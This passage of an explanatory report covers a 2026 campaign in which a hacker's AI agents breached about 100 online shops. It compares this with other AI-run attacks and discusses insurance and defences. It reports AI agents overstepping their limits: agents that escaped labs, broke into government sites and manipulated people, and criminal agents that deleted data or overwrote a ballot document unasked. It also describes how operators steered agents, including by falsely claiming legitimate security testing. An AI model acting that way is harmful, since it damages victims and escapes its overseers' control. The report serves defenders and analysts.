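Most of the attempts failed, but even a failed attempt can be a nuisance. Antipov writes that some tasks ran for more than five days. Probing for that long may slow a shop's pages or leave it with fake accounts and orders to clear up.

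According to Antipov, the agents' main aim was to run commands on a server without logging in. A shop's web server has to read the customer database, so an intruder who controls the server can usually read it too. Most of the successful break-ins therefore probably gave the hacker access to customer data, whether or not anyone copied it.

A webshell can preserve an intruder's access even after the shop installs an update that fixes the flaw they used to get in. NorForge confirmed webshells on some of the sites. It is unclear how many of the other breaches left one behind, but most probably did, because the hacker wanted lasting access.

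Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker stole. The 600,000 card records mentioned in some articles about the break-ins came from the earlier card-theft campaign.

The gap exists partly because Cairn's notes stop once the agents report success. If the hacker later returned through the webshell and copied the customer database by hand, the panel would have no trace of it. The best evidence would be in the victims' logs or wherever the hacker stores files.

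Some data may have left the shops even where nobody meant to steal it. An agent sends what it reads to its language model, which normally runs on another company's computers. If an agent opened a customer table to check that its access worked, the rows it read would have gone to the model's provider, and some might have ended up in the notes on the panel. The amounts were probably small, but a company that looks only for bulk copying would miss them.

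A stranger may also have copied the passwords on the open panels, so a victim has to change its passwords and access keys as well as delete the webshell. Antipov says the panels looked as if a visitor could also interfere with the agents' work, though the researchers did not test this.

### What lasting access to a checkout allows

Many shops leave the storage of card numbers to a payment company, so a thief who copies the shop's database gets names, addresses, order histories and scrambled passwords, but no card numbers. A skimmer, which is code hidden in the checkout page, copies card details as customers type them. It also captures the CVV, which card-industry rules forbid shops to keep after a payment. Controlling a checkout page for a month can therefore be worth far more to a card thief than a copy of the database.

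Some checkouts send the customer to the payment company's own page, where a script on the shop's site can't read what the customer types. But an intruder who controls the shop's server can show a fake payment page first. Customers may notice only that they had to enter their details twice.

If one visit in fifty leads to an order, a hundred shops within the hacker's traffic limits would take between 400,000 and 3 million orders a month, depending on how busy they are. That is a rough upper limit on how many payments the hacker could have watched each month with a skimmer on every site. The number of different cards would be smaller because some customers order more than once, and some of the breached sites, such as SharkNinja's, had no checkout.

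There is no public evidence that the hacker did this. Antipov and Radar Digital describe tools for getting back into the sites, but neither mentions a skimmer on any of them. The hacker did have a reason to wait, because a skimmer that goes live just before the busiest weeks for online shops collects more cards before anyone finds it. Those weeks start around Black Friday, which fell on 27 November, and the break-ins took place between late September and mid-October. This is only a guess about the hacker's plans, but the possibility would have been a good reason for shops to check their sites before the holidays.

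Intruders with such access could do more than steal card details. A shop's server often holds the keys it uses to deal with its payment company, and some of these would let an intruder issue refunds to their own accounts. Intruders could also email customers from the shop's real address, quoting real order numbers, which would make a fraudulent message very convincing. Or they could encrypt the shop's files and demand a ransom.

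The hacker might also sell the access to other criminals, as some who specialise in breaking in do. This would suit someone who has breached more shops than they have time to exploit. In another AI-run campaign, agents running on OpenAI's Codex with a DeepSeek model broke into PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors mass attacks on the internet, could not tell whether the attacker was collecting access for other criminals or preparing to steal data or deploy ransomware. It noted that earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion.

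A sale would make the danger harder for the victims to judge. The buyer may be more skilled than the original hacker or have different aims, and may turn up months later, when the shop has stopped looking.

### Side sites and vendors

SharkNinja and Cummins both said their breaches were outside their main systems. SharkNinja's may have been minor. If its support site was separate, with its own server and passwords, the intruder could have found little on it that wasn't already public. The main risk would have been to visitors, because an intruder could replace a product manual with a malicious file, and people tend to trust downloads from a manufacturer's own site.

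But sites are often less separate than they look. An administrator may use the same password for the support site and the shop. A forgotten settings file may contain a key to the company's cloud account. Side sites also tend to get less attention and fewer updates, which may leave an intruder a way in, like the forgotten control panel the agents used in Satter's story. It therefore matters whether SharkNinja's site was "standalone," as its statement said, and only the company can check that.

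When a vendor runs a company's site, the company may not control the server or have its logs. Cummins had to rely on somebody else to find out what had happened, which may explain why its statement was the vaguest of the three. The vendor may also run other clients' sites on the same server, in which case a single break-in could affect companies that don't appear in the hacker's notes.

Customers can lose just as much through a breach at a supplier, even if the company's own systems are secure. The Hacker News' *Trezor Says ShipMonk Breach Exposed 67,000 U.S. Customers' Data* (2026) describes an unrelated case at Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. A breach at its shipping provider, ShipMonk, exposed the personal and order data of another 67,000 of Trezor's American customers. That data was supposed to have been deleted long before. A leaked home address alone puts the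 buyer of such a device in danger, because a thief then knows where to look for the cryptocurrency.

Nothing suggests that the Cummins site held data of that kind, and many vendor-run sites contain only marketing pages. The risk to Cummins depends on what data the vendor stored and which other systems its server could reach. Cummins had not described either when it spoke to Reuters.

### Disclosures since October

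None of the three named companies seems to have added to its statement by early December. It is unclear whether any victim has notified a regulator or its customers because of this campaign, or whether the authorities in any of the four countries are investigating it.

The companies' silence is limited evidence that the break-ins were harmless. In the United States, state laws generally require a notice when an intruder has obtained certain kinds of personal information, and a webshell on a server does not always meet that test. Japan, Canada and Australia also tie their reporting duties to personal information. A shop that removed the webshell and found no sign that data had been copied may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that it had nothing to report, and a shop that never found the webshell would not have reported anything.

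A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. One breached website would rarely be material for a company the size of Deere or Cummins.

Breach notices also take time. *Revolve Puts Data Breach Victim Count at 1.5 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 9 November that the online fashion retailer Revolve had told Indiana's attorney general that a September breach had affected 1,515,073 people. The count became public roughly six to ten weeks after the break-in. With a similar delay, counts from the October campaign's victims would appear between early November and late December, so some could still be unpublished.

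Retailers suffered breaches regularly before anyone had AI agents, so without a technical link, a shared month and country are weak evidence that the agents were behind a particular breach. Revolve's breach could belong to the 100-company campaign only if it happened in the last six days of September, and no published evidence shows that it did. *Iris Plaza Breach May Have Exposed Data of 7.7 Million Customers* (Arghire, 2026) describes another candidate, a breach at a Japanese shopping platform. Japan was one of AIA0001's main targets, and Satter mentions a recent series of hacks there that people attributed to criminals using AI. But Iris Plaza's hackers got into an external cloud service that the company used, whereas AIA0001's typical task was to attack a shop's own website.

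A breach notice from one of the affected companies might be hard to link to these break-ins. Such notices usually give the dates and the kinds of data involved but seldom describe how the intruder worked, and the company may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Reuters and NorForge are best placed to make the link, because both have seen the names in the hacker's records and could compare them with new notices.

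## How much the human operator did, compared with other AI-run attacks

Satter wrote that the hacker behind these breaches "did almost none of the work." Snorre Fagerland told Reuters that his find was evidence that commercially available AI agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Fagerland is probably right about the break-ins, but the hacker had plenty to do before the agents started and would have more to do after they finished.

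### What the hacker still had to do

The hacker had to choose online shops as targets, set up fourteen panels, connect them to AI accounts and arrange a supply of shops to attack. Snorre thought the hacker had automated that supply extensively. A competent programmer might need three days to write the scripts, or less with an AI's help. Three eight-hour days across 1,200 sites is about a minute per site.

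The agents also started with some advice, but the hacker's instruction was too short to contain much more than the kinds of weakness to try first.

A Cairn operator can help during an attack by adding hints to the agents' notes. Neither Satter nor Snorre reports how many of the successful projects contained hints. This omission is the biggest gap in the evidence for Fagerland's claim, since one good hint can save an agent hours of work. However, he could see any hints when he read the notes, and he still concluded that the agents didn't need supervision.

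The number of targets also limits how much the hacker can have helped with each attack. Someone who worked eight hours a day for three weeks would have had 168 hours, or about eight minutes for each of the 1,200 sites. Even a team of three would have had only about 25 minutes per site. If one person had spent all 168 hours on the hundred or so successful attacks, each would have received about 100 minutes of attention out of 23 hours. But the hacker couldn't know in advance which attacks would succeed, so the true figure is probably well below that.

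These are averages, so the operator could have given a few targets much more attention than the rest. A big company with a forgotten control panel, for example, might have tempted the operator to spend an afternoon helping the agents. The averages don't rule that out, but it probably didn't happen, because Satter credits the agents with every step of that break-in.

Cairn stops when the agents report success. The hacker would then have to pick out the shops worth robbing, install skimmers and turn the stolen cards into money. The card thief in Gambit's case typed 1,951 prompts, at least one of them to correct an agent that had put a script in the wrong place. The October hacker may have had less to do partly because the campaign hadn't reached these later steps.

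### Two other criminals on the open panels

Besides AIA0001, Fagerland watched a card thief and a hacker who wanted agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Satter. If the robbery had worked, the agents would have carried out nearly the whole crime. A thief still has to use or sell stolen card numbers, but stolen cryptocurrency is already money, and the transfer is hard to reverse.

Satter wrote only that the hacker "tried" this, which suggests that the attempt failed. It is unclear how far the agents got. Exchanges are hard targets, and many keep most of their customers' coins offline, so an agent that gained control of an exchange's website might still be unable to move them.

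At least one operator may have automated the theft of data as well as the break-in. That operator put the login for a store of stolen data into a task, most likely so that the agent could deliver the files itself. Snorre does not identify the operator, who may or may not be the card thief.

These operators are hard to compare with AIA0001 because, as Radar Digital noted, the criteria for success were different. An agent that has to empty an exchange can fail at a point where one of AIA0001's agents would already have reported success.

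### Attacks in which people stayed involved

Claims that AI agents can run attacks nearly alone go back at least to November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking into it. *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, describes the operations as modest in scope and successful in only a few cases.

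Some security researchers doubted that the attacks were that autonomous. Anthropic had not published technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let outsiders check its account. It had also acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so someone had to verify what Claude found. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent sends a thousand requests and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done more than 99% of the work by number of actions, but the attack may depend on the five decisions.

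The October campaign seems to have had no such approval steps. Better models probably explain part of this, but the hackers also had different aims. Spies who want to stay hidden in a government network have good reason to approve each risky step, but thieves with a thousand other shops on their list lose little if an agent sets off an alarm at one of them.

The ransomware group Aur0ra worked closely with its AI agent in a campaign that Gambit's Eyal Sela described on 27 August 2026. Between 8 April and 21 May, the group used the agent in Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into at least seven companies. The evidence came from infrastructure the group had left exposed. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the attack to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call." The engineer in that comparison was a Claude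 model running in Cursor. The hackers repeatedly told the model they were running legitimate security tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026).

Seven companies in six weeks is about one every six days, while the October hacker's agents broke into about five a day. Getting into a company's internal network is usually harder than planting a webshell on an online shop, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of letting the agents work alone. But a person who has to take part in every attack can work on only a few at once.

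Operating an AI-run attack doesn't require much skill. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, June 2026) describes a case that the research group OALABS reconstructed from the attacker's sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacker often gave only vague prompts and left Claude to find possible weaknesses and write the code to exploit them.

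The attacker had installed the agents on someone else's server, and the server's owner noticed and copied the whole working directory, including the prompts, the tools and the model's reasoning. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex* reports that the directory also contained the attacker's CV. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, OALABS traced the Claude installation to a software developer whose machine an intruder had broken into on 2 February. Two weeks later, a full copy of the installation was running on a server the attacker controlled.

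OALABS analysed more than 1,000 sessions, or about 70 for each breached company. Some may have been the developer's, and others must have involved failed attacks, but the attacker evidently had to return to the agents repeatedly. This attacker contributed a lot of time but little expertise, while the October hacker seems to have contributed little of either once an attack had begun.

The operator who ran Hermes on DeepSeek also took part in that campaign, which Unit 42 described in July. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* links the campaign's confirmed impact to manual exploitation. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that the agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read the operator's instructions.

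### Attacks that ran mostly by themselves

In September 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group described an attack in which agents stole thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours. CyberInsider dates the attack to the second quarter of the year. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents handled troubleshooting and switched between internet addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

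The prepared instructions, called playbooks, make it harder to measure how much of the work the human did. A playbook sets out how the agents should scan and what they should collect, so somebody has made many of the decisions before the attack begins. Cairn's built-in prompts provide some of the same guidance. Counting only what the operator typed during an attack leaves out these earlier decisions. It is also unclear whether a person or an AI carried out the first break-in.

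The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, as expecting criminals to move toward "attacks that are faster than we can respond to." The October break-ins don't fit that description very well, because they took 23 hours each, which left a well-monitored shop some time to notice.

In October 2026, TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security arm, described three operations against Japanese organisations that varied widely in their use of AI. The most automated, run that same month, used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing tool. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the tool divided the work among 44 agents, which handled everything from the first survey to copying data and writing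 reports. The agents could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, faced what TrendAI calls "validation activity". This may mean only that the agents tested for weaknesses, so the 19 were not necessarily all breached. The platform wrote a report on each organisation in the same format. TrendAI worked from the operator's exposed server, but it is unclear how the operator chose the targets or how often they intervened.

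In TrendAI's second case, a person led the attack for 24 days and used a language model to plan faster and build tools. The third operator was experienced and used AI only to write tools and scripts, in at least six campaigns between January and October. CyberStrikeAI is free, so both could have automated far more. They may have wanted to keep control, or been skilled enough not to need an agent. These attacks all happened in the same country within a few months, so how much the human does seems to depend on the operator's preferences as well as on what the models can do.

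The October campaign most resembles the August and September espionage campaign that Unit 42 studied, which also ran on Cairn. Zorz reports that its operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The agents reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. At a standards body, they overwrote a document for a ballot that was still open. A careful spy would be unlikely to want the attention this could draw, so the agents may have done it without being told to.

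The table sets the main comparison cases beside the October campaign.

| Case and tools | When | What people did | Reported victims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage: Claude Code | September 2025 | Chose targets and approved key steps | A few of about 30 targets | Anthropic's own records |
| OALABS case: Claude Code and Codex | From February 2026 | Gave vague prompts over many sessions | 14 companies | Full session logs |
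| Aur0ra: Cursor | April–May 2026 | Worked alongside the agent | At least 7 companies | Exposed server |
| Six-hour theft: coding chatbot and playbooks | Second quarter of 2026 | Assembled the agents | Thousands of passwords and keys | Google's investigations |
| TrendAI's first case: CyberStrikeAI | October 2026 | Unclear | At least 19 organisations tested, not all necessarily breached | Exposed server |
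| 100-company campaign: Cairn | September–October 2026 | Built the target feed and wrote a short instruction | More than 100 companies | Open panels and a few victims' statements |

Most of these cases became known because somebody left a server open or lost control of one. That probably makes unsupervised attacks look more common than they are. An operator who runs agents around the clock needs a server, and often a control panel, that researchers can find, while a hacker who asks a chatbot for advice at home leaves much less to find.

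### What was new in the October campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) measures what AI adds to an attack in terms of speed, scale and depth. The October campaign stands out mainly for its scale. The operators Unit 42 described tried at least 19 organisations in two weeks, while the October hacker tried about 400 sites a week. That was only about three times the rate of the card thief, who was already launching about 17 Cairn projects a day. The October campaign was unremarkable in depth, since a webshell on a shop's server gives an intruder much less access than Aur0ra had inside its victims' networks.

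The operators in Unit 42's case had been giving equally short instructions since August, but that case became public only in November, so the October hacker's instructions seemed newer at the time than they do now. The October hacker added an automated supply of targets, so nobody had to type even a domain name.

The price is also less new than the headlines suggest. The card thief had probably paid a similar amount per breach, and some attackers pay nothing. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August that some hackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies. OALABS's attacker, who had a copy of a developer's Claude installation, may have been doing the same. But the October campaign showed that someone paying for the AI could try more than a thousand sites on a small budget.

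The break-ins mostly used old methods. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese version of TrendAI's report, notes that attackers still get in through outdated public systems and poor settings.

Other attackers are also automating their work. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported in mid-November that investigators had found about 1,000 such servers since October. Most hosted tools like ARTEX, an autonomous penetration-testing system that hackers have used against organisations in Japan and South Korea. The number of attackers could be far smaller, since one operator may run many servers, as AIA0001 did, and legitimate testers may run some of them. Even so, Fagerland's two dozen panels were probably a small part of the total.

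### Agents that exceeded an AI company's instructions

Satter's story also mentions agents from major AI companies that escaped from computer labs, broke into government websites and tried to manipulate people without permission. Nobody at those companies had ordered a break-in, whereas the agents in the October campaign were following the hacker's orders. The campaign is therefore evidence of what agents can do for a criminal, but little evidence of whether they will stay within a well-meaning operator's limits.

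A criminal's agents can also exceed their instructions, as the card thief's did when they deleted the bicycle retailer's tables. A thief or an AI company that leaves dozens of agents running at once will miss most such mistakes. But an AI company can stop its agents, warn the victims and hand over the logs. The October hacker had no reason to do any of this, so the victims relied on Fagerland finding the panels.

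## How insurers and the security industry responded

On 19 October, the day Reuters published its story, the insurance trade paper Claims Journal reported in *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) that cyber insurance rates had fallen by about 5% so far in 2026, after a 13% drop in 2025. Meanwhile, the FBI's count of American cyber losses rose from about $16 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. A cyber policy typically covers damages owed after a data breach, the cost of recovery and profits lost during the disruption.

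### The market before the break-ins

Prices probably kept falling because insurers were still making money. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarises figures from the association of American state insurance regulators. Hinton reports that US premiums grew 3.5% in 2025 to about $9.46 billion, while the number of claims grew 20% to 56,323. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and legal defence, rose from 48.7% to 53%, which still left insurers 47 cents of each premium dollar for other expenses and profit.

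When the ratio last passed 50%, during the pandemic's ransomware surge, prices rose immediately. Christopher Graham, an analyst at the rating agency AM Best, told Reinsurance News that prices were still falling this time. Insurers and brokers interviewed by S&P Global in July thought prices were still high enough to cover the risk. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that further reductions were becoming harder to get by September.

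Few small businesses had bought cyber insurance, despite the low prices. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that only 10% to 20% of small and midsize firms have it, according to Claims Journal. *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Helga Munger of Munich Re, who put the share of small firms below 10% in Britain and Europe and at perhaps 20% to 30% in the United States. A survey by the insurer Travelers put it at 50% of small American businesses, but *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the survey only questioned people who already buy business insurance. Many of the smaller shops in the October campaign therefore probably had no cyber cover.

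### What insurers and brokers said

The insurance press covered the break-ins extensively but added little to Reuters' reporting. Claims Journal and Insurance Journal reprinted the Reuters text, the latter under the headline *How One Hacker Used AI Agents* (Satter, 2026), and Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) retold it. None of the three seems to quote an insurer, and no insurer appears to have commented publicly on the campaign.

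The campaign was probably too small to matter much to insurers. The regulators' report cites data from the insurer Coalition showing an average claim of $116,000. If all hundred or so breached companies had cover and made an average claim, the total would be about $12 million, just over 0.1% of a year's US premiums. If only 10% to 20% had cover, it would be closer to $2 million.

Sano (2026) reported in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications in October. Sompo's claims that month were 2.5 times their average over the year to September, and its customers' inquiries about adding cover tripled. Neither company linked the rise to Cairn. Japan was one of AIA0001's main targets, but other attackers were also active there.

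Tokio Marine still expected its losses to stay within its plan for the year, which is believable if the surge was short. One month at three times the normal level adds two months of claims, increasing the year's total by 17%. If the average cost per claim stayed the same, that would raise a loss ratio of 53% to about 62%. A whole year at the October level would raise it to 159%. The number of notifications may also overstate the surge, because some will turn out to be false alarms or minor incidents.

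The broker Marsh had similar figures for its own clients, who reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI but gave no count. She called AI "an amplification of risk in all areas" rather than a new peril. Two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend, and a broker earns money when worried companies buy more cover, but the increase is large.

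Other warnings concerned different attacks. In July, after an OpenAI system broke into another company, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) raised the possibility of more frequent claims. In November, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Coalition* that the insurer believed AI could raise claims and premiums as email and payment fraud became more frequent.

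Cyber insurance rates may be about to start rising. In late October, Insurance Insider's *Knowledge gap stymies cyber growth in middle market ‘meatball’* described signs that rates were firming. Swiss Re expects global cyber premiums of $17.1 billion in 2027, and the research company GlobalData expects $18.3 billion. Premium totals could grow because of new customers as well as higher prices.

### Why cheap attacks worry an insurer

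An insurer's claims bill depends on frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) notes that premiums lag behind changes in both. A policy sold in September at a price based on 2025 claims will stay in force at that price for most of 2027, even if attacks change.

In 2025, Chubb's large American customers made fewer claims, but the average cost per claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. *Fewer claims, bigger bills* (Heaton, 2026) reports that small firms claimed more often in the United States and Europe. Their average claim fell to about $142,000 in the United States but rose from about $51,000 to $83,000 in Britain and Europe. Agents that can attack a thousand shops at once would mainly add small claims like these.

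Small claims are relatively expensive for insurers to handle because each one needs some investigation, and a forensic specialist's fee does not fall in proportion to the size of the business. In August, Claims Journal (2026) recommended that insurers arrange quick, fixed-fee investigations for very small businesses. Insurers can also raise the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, but small businesses then bear more of the cost.

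The security company GuidePoint argued that risk models built on attacker effort need revisiting (*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, Hinton, 2026). If an insurer's model treats a small shop as safe because a break-in would take a skilled person all day, the premium will be too low once an agent can do the work for a few dollars.

A more serious problem for insurers is accumulation, in which many customers suffer losses from one cause. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, close to the American average. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 130 would be very unusual.

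Suppose 3,000 of these customers use the same shop software. Attackers find a flaw in it once every twenty years on average, and get into a tenth of those shops before a fix is available. That averages 15 extra claims a year, which a modest price increase would cover. But all 300 claims arrive in one year, so the insurer needs enough money in reserve to pay 400 claims instead of 100.

The agents in the October campaign studied each site separately and found different ways in, so the campaign doesn't look like this kind of event. A better example came two days after the Reuters story, when researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites run on, and European governments took sites offline. Vendors create the same problem. The regulators' report notes that three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and Cummins's breach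 involved a site that an outside vendor ran.

Cheap agents may also link losses that used to be independent. An improvement to DeepSeek's model can, on the same day, make every criminal who uses it better at breaking into every shop. An insurer can't reduce that risk by covering shops that use different software.

Insurers pass much of the accumulation risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global expects reinsurers to continue to absorb the largest share. AM Best warned in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that selling cover to more small firms could add to the risk.

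### Policy wording on AI

Insurers began rewriting their policies before the October break-ins. In March, the broker Lockton reported that some were adding clauses that explicitly cover certain AI-related events. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) described new uncertainty in August about what counts as a hack.

That uncertainty matters most when a company's own agent causes damage, because nobody has broken in. The October victims should have an easier case. An outsider entered their servers without permission, and it makes no obvious difference whether a person or a program issued the commands. A broad exclusion for any loss involving AI could still cause a dispute. Many policies also exclude some state-backed attacks, but evidence that a hacker writes Chinese would not be enough to show that a state backed the attack.

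Insurers can end up paying for hacking losses under older property or liability policies whose prices never allowed for them. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, relays a warning from the rating agency Moody's about this "silent" cyber exposure.

### Security firms after October

Satter's story cited the security company Bitsight, which had reported the week before that criminals were increasingly discussing autonomous agents on their forums. These discussions are weak evidence of attacks, since many people who discuss a tool never use it successfully. Firms that help companies after a breach had more direct evidence.

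Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms about what the industry was calling "Black October". Most reported a sharp increase, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The table shows some of their answers.

| Firm | October 2026 result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
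| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no rise in severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No increase | October 2025 |

These companies all sell security products or services, and most benefit if customers are alarmed. A firm's count can also rise because it gains customers, and it is unclear which firms allowed for that. The flat counts at Sophos and Huntress are useful because those companies had the same reason to report a surge. The Japanese insurers' figures point to a real increase, at least in Japan, because insurers pay when claims rise.

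Rapid7 vice president Christiaan Beek said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe incidents stayed level, a pattern that fits what cheap agents would be expected to do. He was wary of the idea that AI was overwhelming defenders. Sophos, by contrast, saw no rise in incidents, but its billable hours rose 23%, so the average case took more work.

The surge also made help harder to get. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One American company that had agreed to pay a ransom had to wait because the criminals were too busy. In a month like that, a small shop that waits until after a break-in to look for a specialist may not find one, and even an insured shop depends on its insurer's specialists being available.

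### Defences at each stage of an attack

A company can only protect the sites it knows about, so the first defence is an inventory of everything it has online, including old support pages and sites run by vendors. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases, such as SharkNinja's support site and the forgotten control panel in Satter's story. Sompo, working with the security company Trend Micro and others, planned to start selling a service in December that checks customers' systems for weaknesses over the internet. Sompo profits from the service but also has to pay if it misses something, so it has a better incentive to be thorough than most sellers do.

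Control panels should not be open to the whole internet. A company can restrict them to staff connections and require a second proof of identity. Both measures can fail. One of the card thief's agents read the one-time codes from a shop's database, and attackers often get in through outdated remote-access software.

Installing fixes as soon as they come out removes the publicly known flaws that many agents rely on. CISA, the US government's cyber agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting so that organisations can fix those first. The regulators' report cites Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the list, down from 38%. It also cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. If the estimate is even roughly right, a shop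 that installs updates once a month will often be too late.

Nobody else will publish a fix for a shop's custom code, but the shop can run the attackers' tools on its own site before the attackers do. Strix is free, and the card thief's average scan cost about $25, far less than a human test. The shop should scan a copy of the site if it can, because agents make destructive mistakes, and it still needs a programmer to fix the flaws the agents find.

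Nearly a day of probing gives defenders time to notice an intruder, but an agent can work slowly. An alarm that only counts requests would catch a burst of password attempts like the one in Amazon's university case, but it might miss an agent that acts every few minutes, which is slower than many shoppers click. Looking for odd requests from one visitor over many hours should work better, unless the agent keeps changing its internet address.

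There is little direct evidence on how often such monitoring stops an agent. Claims Journal's October article cites an IBM study in which breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations using AI and automation for security, and $5.93 million at those without. IBM sells such tools. The organisations that buy them may have larger security teams and better security practices, so the tools probably account for only part of the $1.93 million difference.

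If an intruder gets in, monitoring the checkout can limit the theft. Since March 2025, the card industry's security standard has required many shops to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and check for unauthorised changes. An intruder could switch off a check that runs on the shop's server, so it should run elsewhere. Gambit confirmed skimmers by checking shops from outside, which is some evidence that this works. Checkout monitoring won't detect an intruder who copies orders directly from the server, so the shop still has to search for webshells.

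Backups help most when an attack destroys data or locks it for ransom. The insurer Cowbell reported that its customers' average ransom payment fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. In Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026), Cowbell's claims director named better preparation, including robust backups, as one of the main reasons. Cowbell also credited its own negotiators and claims handling.

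Backups failed in two ways in the card-theft campaign. An agent can delete any backup the website can reach, as happened at the bicycle retailer, so at least one copy has to be kept out of reach. If a shop restores its site without removing the intruder, the skimmer may come back, as it did at the wine retailer. Testing a restoration in advance would reveal the first problem but probably not the second. Backups also can't undo a theft. Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*, notes that a company that restores everything may still have to notify customers and deal with lawsuits and regulators.

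### New defences or faster use of old ones

Sela concluded from the card thefts that companies need a "resilience-first mentality" and security products that match the speed of AI. Resilience means planning for attacks that succeed, and Sela had good reason to recommend it after watching agents find a different route into each company. The advice still calls for some caution because Sela's employer, Gambit, sells security products.

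Max Henderson leads incident response at Kroll, which earns more when companies need its help. In *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026), he said that the past six months had changed the industry more than the previous six years, and he attributed the change to AI.

Lauren Winchester of Travelers was less convinced that attackers had changed their methods. She told Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*, that most ransomware groups still get in through vulnerable remote-access software and cheap access bought from other criminals. She was discussing ransomware, but Sanabria thought the October break-ins also relied mostly on flaws that are easy to prevent. Marsh likewise listed familiar weaknesses that attackers now exploit faster, including unpatched software, exposed systems and weak identity controls.

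The evidence from these campaigns mostly supports familiar security measures over new products. About eleven in twelve of the October attempts failed, even though the targets were ordinary shops with no special defence against AI, and closing the simple holes would probably have stopped many of the rest. The case for new products is stronger with unpublished flaws, because a company can't patch them in advance and has to detect the intruder instead.

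But a shop owner who also packs the orders can't install every fix within ten hours or read logs at night. For many small shops, the realistic way to get fixes faster is to move to a hosted service that patches all its customers' sites at once. That would protect them from much of what the October agents did, but thousands of shops would then run on the same software, and one new flaw could expose them all.
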